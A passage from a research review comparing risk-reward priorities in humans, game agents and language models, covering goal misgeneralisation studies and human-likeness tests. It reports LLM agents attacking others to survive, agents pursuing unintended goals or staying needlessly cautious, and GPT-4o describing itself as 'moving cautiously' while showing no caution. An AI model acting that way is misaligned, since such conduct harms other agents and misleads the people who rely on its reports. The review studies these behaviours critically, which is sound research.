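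Their timing was less sensible. When players decided to go, they hesitated longer if the predator was more dangerous or they had more to lose. Hesitating gave the token more time to vanish and didn't make the trip safer, because the predator was equally likely to wake at any moment. Bach also checked whether hesitating helped players get back faster, and found that an extra 100 milliseconds of delay shortened the return by only 0.9 milliseconds.

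He attributes this to expectations that people bring from outside the game. In nature, food can attract a predator as well as its prey, and the predator loses interest after waiting in vain. Someone who expects danger to fade like this should wait a little, and longer when more is at stake. A reward-trained agent with no such background would presumably learn to go at once or not at all. Its timing could then differ from people's even if it valued the tokens exactly as they do.

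The story around the game also affects how long people hesitate. In another of Bach's experiments, 22 people played by the same rules, but instead of facing a predator they moved a lever that "static" might disrupt. They hesitated for 501 milliseconds on average, compared with 576 with the predator. Hesitation still increased with the danger and the possible loss, by about as much as before. *Representation of probabilistic outcomes during risky decision-making* found a similar pattern in a version that paid £6 a token on six randomly chosen trials. People approached more slowly when the threat or the loss was larger, although this did not maximise their reward.

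*Cortical-limbic circuit dynamics of approach-avoidance conflict in humans* (Staveland, Oberschulte and colleagues, 2026) uses a more recent game that is closer to the platform level with the spikes, because players have lives to lose. Players steer Pac-Man along a corridor with five dots and a ghost at the far end. The closer they get, the more likely the ghost is to attack. They can turn back at any time and keep the dots they have eaten. If the ghost catches them, they lose one of three lives and all the points from that trial.

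The 191 people who played online ate 3.83 dots per trial on average. They turned back when the ghost was about 17% of the corridor's length away, and went closer when the last dot was a large one, worth 20 points instead of 10. People also differed in how close they were willing to go. Pac-Man moves at a constant speed after a single key press, so dexterity should explain little of this, unlike in a jump over spikes. However, the instructions told players to balance the danger against the reward, which may have made them more willing to leave a dot behind. Converting the turning distance into a break-even risk would require knowing how likely an attack was at that distance and how often players escaped.

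People sometimes protect themselves even when nothing is threatening them. In *Functional sophistication in human escape*, players gathered fruit in a virtual environment where a threat might attack. They avoided all contact with the threat in 81.8% of attacks in one experiment and 75.4% in another. They also sought shelter with no threat present in 16.2% and 7.1% of rounds. Whether this sheltering was wasted time or a sensible precaution depends on how likely they thought an attack was.

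In all these games, people weigh danger against tokens, points or fruit. None of the results shows how much risk a person will accept to save a given amount of time, which we would need to know to compare people with the agent in the mouse arena. These experiments also didn't include reward-trained agents, and Han and colleagues didn't include people. Bach's game would be a good place to start, because its rules fix the danger and the best timing is known. If researchers trained an agent on it with a human-like reaction delay, they could compare the agent's choice of tokens with people's, and separately compare how long each hesitates.

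### Language models and the "survival instinct"

Language models differ as test subjects because they can respond to a written description of danger without having practised the game. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed eight models in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures that compete for food. Agents use energy whether they move or stand still, regain it from food, and die when it runs out. The models received these rules but no instruction to survive.

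In one experiment, the researchers told each model to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. In the dangerous version, a poison zone lay in the way, and the instructions warned that stepping on it would soon kill the agent. In a second experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food on the grid. Either could kill the other and take its energy, or share its own. The researchers then repeated this experiment with one added sentence: "You are a player in a simulation game."

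| Model | Went for treasure, safe path | Went for treasure, poison | Attacked, original prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33.3% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
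| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83.3% | 50% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals and attacks as signs of a survival instinct that models absorb from human writing. This is somewhat plausible, since people write a great deal about staying alive, and a model trained on that writing could well have learned to avoid death in a story. (Their text and table report opposite effects of the "game" sentence on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The figures here come from the table.)

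A single survival instinct does not explain these results well, though. A model that valued its survival highly should both avoid the poison and be more willing to kill for energy. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its runs but walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused the poison, but it never attacked and shared its energy in 83.3% of runs, which may have reduced its own chance of survival. Only GPT-4o consistently showed both behaviors, and adding one sentence to its prompt cut its attack rate from 83.3% to 16.7%.

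The researchers take this drop as a hint that GPT-4o's aggression was genuine, because it mostly disappeared when the prompt said the scenario was a game. The opposite conclusion seems at least as reasonable. If the attacks came from a stable priority, changing the wording should have had a limited effect, as replacing the predator with static did in Bach's experiments. It seems more likely that the model inferred what kind of story it was in and acted accordingly. The original prompt encouraged a particular kind of story by listing each agent's parent and descendants and asking for the agent's "thoughts and feelings".

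Refusing to enter the poison is also weak evidence of an instinct. A person who read the same warning might reasonably decide that treasure is useless to someone about to die. The agents may not even have been able to reach it. The three models that always went for the treasure advanced 6.7 squares on average in the poison version, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe path to the same location, so they may have died about halfway. If so, the models that turned back gave up nothing, and the 100% scores measure obedience, not whether the agents reached the treasure.

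The experiment also probably used only six runs per condition, since all the rates are multiples of one sixth. If so, GPT-4o's 33.3% means two runs out of six. A gap at least as large as the one between its safe and dangerous runs would then appear about 6% of the time even if there were no real difference between the two versions. The eight models date from 2024 and 2025, so their individual rates are weak evidence about the models in use now.

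GPT-4o's behaviour in the mouse arena makes a general survival instinct look even less likely. Han and colleagues gave it the same crossing task, in pictures and text. Although the model usually stopped at the edge of the poison, it entered the robot's arena without any visible caution, while writing that it was "moving cautiously". It dodged the robot only after seeing it. The prompt probably contributed to this, because it asked for one move at a time and its sample answer described moving towards the goal. The prompt also described a predator that would "catch" the agent, and never mentioned death.

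A researcher could test whether a language model has a stable priority for survival by adapting the gate test described earlier. Each prompt would state the odds of dying, and the researcher would check whether the model's choice changes at about the same odds when the story is about a mine, a laboratory or a board game.

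## Experiments that change the game after training

An agent can earn full reward throughout training without learning the goal its designer had in mind. Suppose the flag in the platform game always stands at the far right. An agent that heads for the flag and an agent that only runs right press the same buttons, so a researcher can't tell from the training record which goal the agent has learned. The same ambiguity makes inverse reinforcement learning difficult. The researcher can resolve it here by moving the flag to the middle of the level after training and watching where the agent goes.

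### The coin that moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this experiment with CoinRun, a platform game that generates its own levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else affects the score. During training, the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, enough variety to learn running and jumping in general.

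The researchers then put the coin at a random reachable spot in each level. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. It differs from an ordinary breakdown, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, and from specification gaming, in which the reward itself is faulty. CoinRun's reward was correct, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so heading for either one earned the reward.

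Counts of missed coins need careful interpretation, because the coin often lies in the agent's path and the agent can get it without seeking it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that chose randomly among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The researchers think the trained agent did slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

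The crude program is an imperfect comparison for that reason. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used a better one in a replication of the experiment at DeepMind, with a different learning algorithm and ten training runs. The researchers made the coin invisible and let the same agent play. Its average reward was nearly the same as with a visible coin, so it was probably picking up visible coins by accident too.

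A little variety in the coin's position during training largely fixes the problem in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it, and that randomizing a larger share of levels helped more. In DeepMind's version, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere.

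Other games need more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes where a piece of cheese always lay in the upper right corner, and the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Letting the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner during training didn't stop this, and the agent relied on location until the region was quite large. A designer also has to guess which feature to vary, and may not realise that a coin's position matters until an agent runs past the coin.

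### Keys, shields and gems

In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had always gone together in training, so the training reward can't settle whether this was a mistake. That depends on the designer's intent or another human standard.

A third game had keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. It pursued a means to the goal even though it was rewarded only for the goal, unlike the earlier agent that stayed at an intermediate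 step because its designer had mistakenly rewarded that step.

Shah and colleagues describe a case that is closer to a trade-off between safety and gain. In their Monster Gridworld, an apple earns 1 point and a collision with a monster loses 1. Shields earn nothing, but a monster that hits a shielded agent destroys both itself and the shield. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

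The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and another on episodes of 200 steps. They then tested both for 200 steps. After destroying the monsters, the agent trained on short episodes kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples than the agent trained on long ones. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem. All the agents had the same reward function, so this overcaution could not have been predicted from the reward function alone. People can also take precautions with no threat in sight, as the players who sheltered from an absent attacker did.

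### Preventing and predicting the wrong goal

Training usually aims for the highest average return, which gives little weight to rare levels. Suppose the coin is away from the wall in one level in a thousand. An agent that always misses it there loses only 0.1% of its possible reward, so training may never correct the mistake. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies an alternative based on *regret*:

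regret on a level = best possible return on that level − the agent's return

On the rare levels, the agent's regret is the full value of the coin, so a training method that selects levels with high regret will keep choosing them. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average return, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly varied levels, though they didn't always find the policy the theory requires. They can also only use levels that the game's generator can produce.

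Armstrong and colleagues first trained their agent on ordinary levels, then had it collect images from 50 levels with moved coins, where it received no reward. An algorithm called ACE used the images to propose two possible reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures. After 100,000 more training steps with the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version that pursued the average of the two rewards, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. ACE's code is proprietary to the company where some of the researchers work, so outsiders can't easily check the result. Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent also had practice on levels with moved coins.

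None of these demonstrations shows how common the problem is, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more systematic. It tests agents from over 100 training pipelines, each in more than 250 changed environments, to see whether knowing the pipeline is enough to predict how an agent will behave in an unfamiliar setting.

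### Making Atari games easier

A changed game may simply be harder, in which case people would do worse as well. *HackAtari* avoids this problem by mostly simplifying the games. It alters values in an Atari game's memory to change or remove one part of the gameplay. The first version (2024) had 50 variations on 16 games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) expanded this to more than 224 variations on over 33 games.

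The 2025 paper tested people and agents trained with several algorithms on the simplified games. People coped well, while the agents' scores dropped sharply. The paper concludes that the agents had learned shortcuts.

For example, a shortcut could cause this in Pong, the table-tennis game. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent could learn to position its own paddle by watching the opponent's. If the opponent then stops moving, the game becomes easier for anyone who watches the ball but much harder for this agent, even though its goal might still be to win.

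A fall in score is therefore weaker evidence about priorities than the CoinRun result, in which the agent kept its skill but went somewhere else. Calling a changed game "simpler" also presumes a human way of playing. A stationary opponent makes Pong simpler for people because they already know that the ball is what matters.

### What people expect from a game

People's training took place before the experiment, in other games and in everyday life. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much players rely on that earlier experience. They built a platform game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They also made versions with the same layout and reward but a different appearance, and one in which climbing a ladder took an unusual sequence of key presses. A different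 group of 120 people played each version. Players were told to finish as quickly as possible but were not told the goal, and dying sent them back to the start.

| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks in place of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
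| Misleading objects, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Disguised empty space, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual clues masked | 20 | 40 |

Nearly everyone who played the original game fetched the key before going to the door. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of the 120 players did. With all the clues masked, so many people gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The averages for that version may leave out the players who struggled most.

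Deaths rose twelvefold between the first version and the last, although the dangers were the same. The death count is a poor measure of how much risk the players would accept, as it is for an agent that is still learning. It should be read with the same caution when a game has changed since the agent was trained.

The full game was too hard for the reward-trained agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues used a smaller game and an agent with an added incentive to explore. Replacing objects with blocks, hiding them among decoys or disguising empty space made no significant difference to how long the agent took to learn. Making similar things look different nearly doubled the time, probably because the agent's type of neural network treats similar-looking patches of the screen alike. These agents learned each version from scratch. An agent trained on the original and then moved to a disguised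 version might well fail, as agents did in the *HackAtari* experiments.

People's expectations can also reduce the reward they earn. In another of Dubey and colleagues' games, the screen showed a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space. The 30 players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random earned almost four times as much reward.

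The players scored badly on the game's reward, but they made a sensible guess about what its designer wanted, since the goal of most games with a princess is to reach her. A well-trained agent would have no basis for that assumption and would probably collect the hidden rewards first. Its play would differ from people's, though neither would be making a mistake given its own goal.

A person would probably expect the coin in CoinRun to be worth collecting, and collecting it earns the reward. In Kauten's Mario environment, coins earn no reward, so a person who stops for them is pursuing a goal that the reward doesn't include. When an agent ignores something that people find valuable, a researcher has to check the reward before concluding that the agent learned the wrong goal. Dubey and colleagues point out that people also learn from other games that moving right usually means progress. Langosco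 and colleagues didn't test human players, so we don't know how many people would run past the coin after playing thousands of levels with it at the end.

### A shortcut or a different goal?

The CoinRun agent may never have learned to notice the coin, rather than having learned the wrong goal. *HackAtari* (2024) treats these as the same thing, describing goal misgeneralisation as the name for shortcut learning in reinforcement learning. The result is the same for a designer who wants the coin, but the difference matters when comparing priorities. Only an agent that recognises the coin and runs past it is giving it up for something else.

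Much of the evidence from CoinRun suggests that agents fail to notice the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask requested help only after the agent had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all. Langosco and colleagues similarly found that the coin made no discernible difference to their agent's estimate of future reward, which was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere.

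Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often their agent would have missed the coin if it had been invisible. The agent missed the visible coin less often than that, which suggests that it responded to the coin a little, unlike DeepMind's agent.

Even if the agent doesn't notice the coin, it may still have a goal. To test whether their agent was heading for the end wall or just moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But its estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall. The part of the network that chose actions and the part that predicted reward had therefore learned different things, neither of which was the coin, so it may be a mistake to look for a single goal behind an agent's behaviour.

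Competence in the new setting is some evidence of a goal, because an agent that merely breaks down tends to get stuck or wander. Langosco and colleagues turn this into a calculation. They ask how probable a path would be if the player were heading for some goal, and how probable it would be if the player were following a fixed rule that reacts only to what is directly in front of it. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, then

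P(goal | path) = P(path | goal) / (P(path | goal) + P(path | rule))

In a small grid, a path that led efficiently to the goal's old location had a probability of over 99.9% of being goal-directed. The probability was about 7% for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The researchers generated these paths themselves instead of taking them from a trained agent, and they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games.

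Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that the agent be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little extra training would enable it to do the task well. ACE provides some evidence that CoinRun agents meet this condition. Its 100,000 extra steps, just 0.05% of the 200 million that the standard agent needed, raised the share of coins collected from about 59% to 72%.

Failure to notice is a less convincing explanation in some of the other games. The agent in Monster Gridworld collected both apples and shields, so it could evidently recognise each. Its preference for shields after the monsters had gone looks more like a misplaced priority. The evidence from the key-collecting agent is mixed. It could tell keys from chests well enough to use them, but it sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display, which is clearly a perceptual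 mistake.

Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It trained with a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that chose a wrong order, the agent kept following and lost points. Its input included the reward it had just received, which could have revealed the mistake, but in training its partner had never led it wrong.

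The exchange-rate method described earlier could help distinguish an agent's priorities from its failures to notice something. A researcher would place the coin at different distances from the agent's path and record how often the agent collects it. If the agent collects coins two steps away but not twenty, it notices them and is weighing them against the delay. If it ignores them at every distance, it probably hasn't learned that they matter. Armstrong and colleagues observed something close to the second result when their standard agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in view just behind the agent. It had nothing left to gain by going right, so even a slight preference for the coin should have made it turn round.

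## What people see when they watch an agent play

Anyone who watches the CoinRun agent jump against the right-hand wall, with the coin just behind it, can tell that it isn't after the coin. Play rarely shows a player's goal this clearly. Viewers usually see a figure run, turn and jump, and have to guess whether a person is controlling it and what the player is trying to achieve. Researchers have mostly studied the first guess, using human-likeness tests. In these tests, viewers judge whether an agent resembles a human player, not whether they approve of how it plays, and a viewer may think an agent plays just like a person but still not want it as a teammate.

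### Telling people and agents apart

In the usual test, a judge watches two clips side by side, one of a person and one of an agent doing the same task. She picks the one that seems human, explains her choice and rates how certain she is. If she can't tell them apart, she will be right about half the time. Devlin and colleagues introduced this version for navigation in 2021, and *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023) added a formal pass mark.

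The researchers used a 3D team combat game with the combat removed. The character starts on an island, jumps across to the main map and runs to a marked spot. They tested three agents that had all learned to reach the spot in about 12 seconds, so skill should not have given any of them away. Two came from the 2021 study and tended to swing the camera wildly, run into walls and sometimes move unusually slowly. The third was a new agent that lost reward for each of these habits and could turn by smaller angles.

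Fifty judges assessed each older agent and 92 assessed the new one, with six pairs of clips per judge. The median judge picked out the human 83% of the time against either older agent, but only 50% of the time against the new one. Milani and colleagues pass an agent if the 95% confidence interval for the median includes 50%, so only the new agent passed. Experience with games made no difference to accuracy. Judges were about as certain of their answers for the new agent as for one of the older ones, although they were right much less often.

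The pass is limited evidence because all the judges in a study saw the same six pairs, so the result depends on only six of the new agent's runs. The median is also coarse when each judge gives only six answers: judges who were right 55% of the time would usually still produce a median of 50%. The new agent is clearly much harder to spot than the other two, but the test could have missed a small difference between it and human players.

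### What judges look for

Milani and colleagues sorted 395 of the judges' written explanations by the features they mentioned, to find out what the judges were relying on. Smoothness of movement was the most common, making up about 40% of the reasons for calling a clip human and 49% of the reasons for calling one non-human. Judges also often mentioned whether the player seemed to be heading for a goal and whether it responded to its surroundings. Some said only that a clip felt natural or looked like their own play.

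More and less accurate judges mentioned smoothness equally often, but the more accurate ones were more likely to take smooth movement as a sign of a person. The others more often took it as a sign of a machine, perhaps because they expected an AI to move perfectly. Smoothness is a useful clue only while agents are jerkier than people, and Milani and colleagues had deliberately made the new agent less jerky. In *How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation* (2022), Zuniga, Milani and colleagues had earlier collected hundreds of judgements of an agent that passed such a test, also to learn which characteristics people consider human.

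Few of these clues concern priorities. Goal-directedness comes closest, but a player can appear to have a goal without showing what it would give up to reach it. One judge did mention danger, noting that a real person would be badly hurt by jumping down as far as the character did. But people make such jumps all the time in games where falling does little harm.

The wording of the question encouraged this confusion, since it asked in which clip the character moved more like a human would "in the real world". Another judge pictured a person holding a controller, and saw bumping into a wall as something a distracted player does. Milani and colleagues checked 53 answers to see whether the judges were thinking of video game play or real life. Eleven clearly referred to video game play, two clearly referred to real life, and the other 40 were unclear. A high score for human-likeness may therefore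 mean either that an agent plays like a human player or that its character moves like a person in real life.

### Agents that borrow human movements

Penalising unnatural habits works only if the designer notices each of them. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead limited its agents to movements learned from people. The agents had to use a simulated robot hand to open a door, hammer in a nail, turn a pen or move a ball, rather than play a game.

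For each task, a network learned a small set of short movements from 22 human demonstrations. The most convincing agent had 16 movements, each nine actions long, and learned through reward training which to use next. In this method, called *action quantisation*, the agent picks from the set instead of controlling every joint at every step. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) added a second level, which groups fine variations of a movement under a coarser type.

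Guo and colleagues had 19 judges, and Luqman and colleagues had 22. Both studies used two tests. In the first, judges saw an agent's clip next to a human's and tried to pick the human's. In the second, they picked the more human-like of two clips, which could both come from agents. The table shows the best agent of each kind, all trained with a learning algorithm called RLPD, and one agent trained by reward without human data.

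| Player | Mistaken for the human, 2025 | Mistaken for the human, 2026 | Share of pairings won, 2025 | Share of pairings won, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | – | – | 74% | 71% |
| Two-level quantisation | – | 43% | – | 54% |
| Action quantisation | 39% | 37% | 71% | 48% |
| RLPD without quantisation | 24% | 25% | 38% | – |
| Reward only | 19% | 18% | 14% | – |

The share of pairings won depends on the opponents. In 2025 the agent won 71% and the person 74%, but both did well partly because they often faced much less convincing agents. The 2026 ranking included only people and agents with one of the two kinds of quantisation. There the agent with ordinary action quantisation won just 48% of its pairings, although its result beside human clips had hardly changed. The direct comparison with human clips is therefore the better guide, and in it judges still picked out the person about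 three times in five.

Luqman and colleagues also showed only the best runs. They recorded 25 runs of each agent on each task, ranked them by a score that combined success with human-likeness, and drew the clips from the top five. They did this for every agent, not just their own, but the 43% still measures how human the agent looks at its best. An ordinary run would probably fool fewer people.

Selecting the best runs can also help some agents more than others. The two-level agent moved the ball to its target in 23% of runs, or about six in 25, so all five of its clips could have shown successes. The ordinary quantised agent succeeded in 17%, or about four in 25, so its best five would typically have included at least one failure. Judges in the 2025 study counted failure against an agent, with comments such as "It fails the task," so a small difference in skill could have looked like a difference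 in human-likeness.

The gap between 43% and 37% is small. If the trials were spread evenly over the ten agents, each figure comes from about 53 judgements and has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points. Luqman and colleagues acknowledge that their findings need more judges and formal significance tests.

Judges can also mistake people for machines. In the 2026 study, one judge took a human demonstration for an agent because the hand overshot the target and corrected itself twice. In the 2025 pen task, only two judges ranked the human clip most human-like, while six chose an agent with action quantisation.

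Borrowing human movements did change how long the agents took, which is closer to a difference in priorities. In the hammer task, RLPD without quantisation drove the nail in with one hard blow and always succeeded. The quantised version used several lighter blows, which judges found more natural, but it succeeded in only 56% of runs. The task allowed the agents 200 steps, while the human demonstrators had needed about 451 on average. When Guo and colleagues raised the limit to 450, the quantised agent's success rate rose to 72%. But the agent was slow because of the movements available to it, so its slowness doesn't show that it had learned to value care over speed.

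### Judging an opponent during play

People may notice more when they play against an agent than when they watch a clip. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, 15 people played against three kinds of opponent in a shooting game where teams of two compete to hold a zone. A team wins by holding the zone for eight seconds in total, and it loses half its progress with each death.

One opponent was a hybrid in which a language model chose, about twice a second, which of four reward-trained skills each team member should use: heading for the zone, fighting, defending the zone or retreating to find health. The other two opponents were the purely reward-trained agent and the scripted one described earlier. When the researchers asked which team was most like competent human players, nine of the 15 people chose the hybrid.

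That result comes from a choice among three agents, none of them very convincing. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the hybrid averaged 2.8, just below the neutral score of 3. The researchers suggest that people may give low ratings when they know they are playing against an AI. The hybrid's lead over the purely reward-trained agent, nine votes to five, could also be due to chance. If players were equally likely to choose either, a split at least this uneven would occur about 42% of the time.

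The players' comments suggest they were looking for variety. Several said the hybrid adapted to them or had no obvious pattern. Its jumping seemed human to some, but one player said the erratic jumping made the team seem like AI. Players also reacted differently to the same priority, self-protection, depending on how predictable it was. One thought the hybrid seemed more human because it went for health packs when its health was low, but another complained that the scripted agents all did so "at the same health percentage".

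### The cautious Mario

Zhou, Machado and Harteveld (2023), in *Cautious Curiosity*, tried to make an agent more human-like by changing what it found rewarding. They wanted an agent that could test Super Mario Bros. the way an ordinary player would, exploring the game instead of rushing to the end. Earlier agents of this kind earn an extra reward for *curiosity*, which grows with the error in their prediction of what will happen next. Zhou and colleagues drew on psychological research suggesting that people are most curious about things that are neither familiar nor completely strange. Up to a threshold, their agent's extra reward rises with the error. Beyond it, the reward falls:

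extra reward = 2 × threshold − error

Ignoring a scaling factor, if the threshold is 10, an error of 4 gives a reward of 4 and an error of 10 gives 10, but an error of 16 gives only 4 and an error of 25 gives −5. The threshold rises as the agent sees more of the game, so the agent gradually tolerates bigger surprises.

Zhou and colleagues asked 100 people to rate 15 one-minute clips for human-likeness. Three clips each showed the cautious agent, an ordinary curious agent, an agent trained without curiosity, an agent that moved at random, and average human players. The researchers report that people found the cautious agent more believable than the other agents and that it remained competitive at the game.

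However, the agent is cautious about unfamiliar situations rather than dangerous ones. It can easily predict a pit that has killed it a hundred times, so the curiosity reward gives it little reason to avoid the pit. The ratings therefore support the idea that moderate curiosity looks human, but they don't show whether the agent risks Mario's life as a human player would.

### Can viewers tell what an agent prioritises?

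Testing how well people read an agent's priorities requires agents whose priorities are already known. The team-combat study allows a partial test because its researchers published the script, the language model's instructions, the reward values and records of how the agents played. They also published 14 player comments on each opponent, written in response to a question about behaviours or patterns that had influenced the players' impressions. Nobody asked the players directly what each opponent was trying to do, so the comments may understate what the players understood.

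Players were quite good at noticing that the scripted team prioritized its health. Retreating when health is low comes first in the script, and eight of the 14 comments mentioned the team going for health. Players disagreed about the team's other priorities. One thought it focused mainly on the objective, while another thought it put killing first. Both were partly right. Under the script, an agent in or near the zone secures it, but one farther away fights any visible enemy before travelling there, so players who see different situations can reach different conclusions.

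Six of the 14 comments about the purely reward-trained agent mentioned that it held back from the zone or attacked before going in. This fits its record in matches between the agent teams, where it fired the most shots and killed about two opponents for each time it died, but won far less often than the others.

The reward values suggest why. A kill earned 3 points, the same as 150 steps inside the zone. A win earned 10, but with a discount factor of 0.99 and 12.5 decisions a second, a win 24 seconds away was worth only about 0.5 points. The players had noticed a priority that the designers probably didn't intend, since the aim of the game was to hold the zone.

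None of the 14 comments mentioned that this agent collected health only about once in 12 episodes, even though its reward included 1.5 points for each pickup. Viewers seem to notice what an agent does more easily than what it leaves out. The reward formula would also have misled anyone who used it to predict this behaviour.

The hybrid was instructed to have one agent take the zone while the other covered it from outside, but only two comments about it described this arrangement. Although most players found the hybrid human-like, they described another opponent's priorities more accurately.

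The contrast is clearer in Pac-Man, where an agent built to fear ghosts scored 944 points and survived 6,490 steps, while one built to chase them scored 2,036 points and survived only 708. The second agent earned about 20 times as many points per step. Someone might think the fearful agent was bad at the game from the scores alone, or the better player from the survival times alone. Both measures are needed to see that the first agent gave up points and the second gave up survival time. A short clip might not show the difference if no ghost came near.

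### Helping viewers see priorities

The simplest way to help viewers is to choose better clips. Most of a run reveals little about the agent's priorities, so a researcher could show only the moments when the agent had two options, such as at the edge of a pit with ledges beside it. She could then ask viewers to predict what the agent will do at a pit they haven't seen. Their answers would show whether they understood how the agent handles risk, which asking how human-like it seems does not.

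Another aid is to split the agent's expected return into its components and show them for each available move. Suppose both Pac-Man agents reach a junction with a ghost to the right. For moving right, the display might show +12 for the chance to eat the ghost and −20 for the danger of being caught for the fearful agent, and +12 and −3 for the other. (These numbers are invented.) A viewer could then see why the fearful agent turns away and the other goes after the ghost, without having to see either one get caught.

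Such a display requires the designer to keep the rewards separate during training, as the Farama Foundation's Mario environment does. The display also shows the network's estimates, which don't always match the agent's actions. A viewer relying on such estimates would have expected the CoinRun agent to stop just before the end wall, but the agent ran straight through once the wall was passable.

The agent's own commentary may be even less reliable. In the mouse arena, GPT-4o's commentary included the phrase "moving cautiously" while its behavior showed no visible caution. Researchers can test any of these aids by giving it to some viewers and not others, then comparing how often each group correctly predicts the agent's choices.

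### Human-like movement without human priorities

An agent can start to pass for human without any change in how its reward treats death. All three navigation agents that Milani and colleagues tested lost 0.01 for each step and 1 for dying, and gained 1 for reaching the target, plus something for getting closer to it. If we ignore the reward for getting closer and discounting, and assume that a death ends the run, each percentage point of risk lowers the expected reward by 0.02. The agent should accept up to two extra steps, or about 0.4 seconds, to avoid one percentage point of risk.

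The new agent kept this ratio of penalties for ordinary steps, but it was also penalized for swinging the camera, hitting walls and moving slowly. The slowness penalty doubled what the agent lost on each slow step, including when it crept carefully along an edge. This change was meant to make the agent look more human, but it also gave the agent less reason to be careful. That may not have affected how it played. On a stretch of map with nothing to fall off, an agent that lost 10 for dying could move exactly like one that lost 0.1, and the judges would be unable to tell them apart.

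*Human-Like Navigation Behavior* (Colbert and Saeedi, 2022) provides further evidence that people judge how human an agent seems mainly by its movement. Colbert and Saeedi built a statistical test that compares short stretches of an agent's path with stretches of people's paths. The test moves each stretch to the same starting point, so it ignores where on the map the player was. It therefore can't distinguish a careful walk along a cliff from the same walk across a field. Colbert and Saeedi report that its results nonetheless agree with people's judgements of which agents seem human. The judges may still have noticed danger, but the test could match their judgements without any information about it.

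Even viewers who notice an inhuman priority may not give it much weight. One player in the team-combat study found it odd that the agents trained only on reward almost never went into the zone, and wrote that a human "would've rushed in, even during the risk of dying once or twice." The player still chose them as the most human-like team because of how they moved in combat.

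## Asking people which play they prefer

To find out which priorities people approve of, a researcher has to ask them directly. In a *preference comparison*, the researcher shows a person two pieces of play and asks which is better. People can usually say which of two runs they would rather see, even if they couldn't say how many seconds a death is worth.

Developers can also use the answers to train an agent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a program fits a reward function to people's comparisons, and the agent trains on that reward. Developers use this method for language models as well as game agents. The designer no longer has to write the reward function, but does have to assume something about how people choose.

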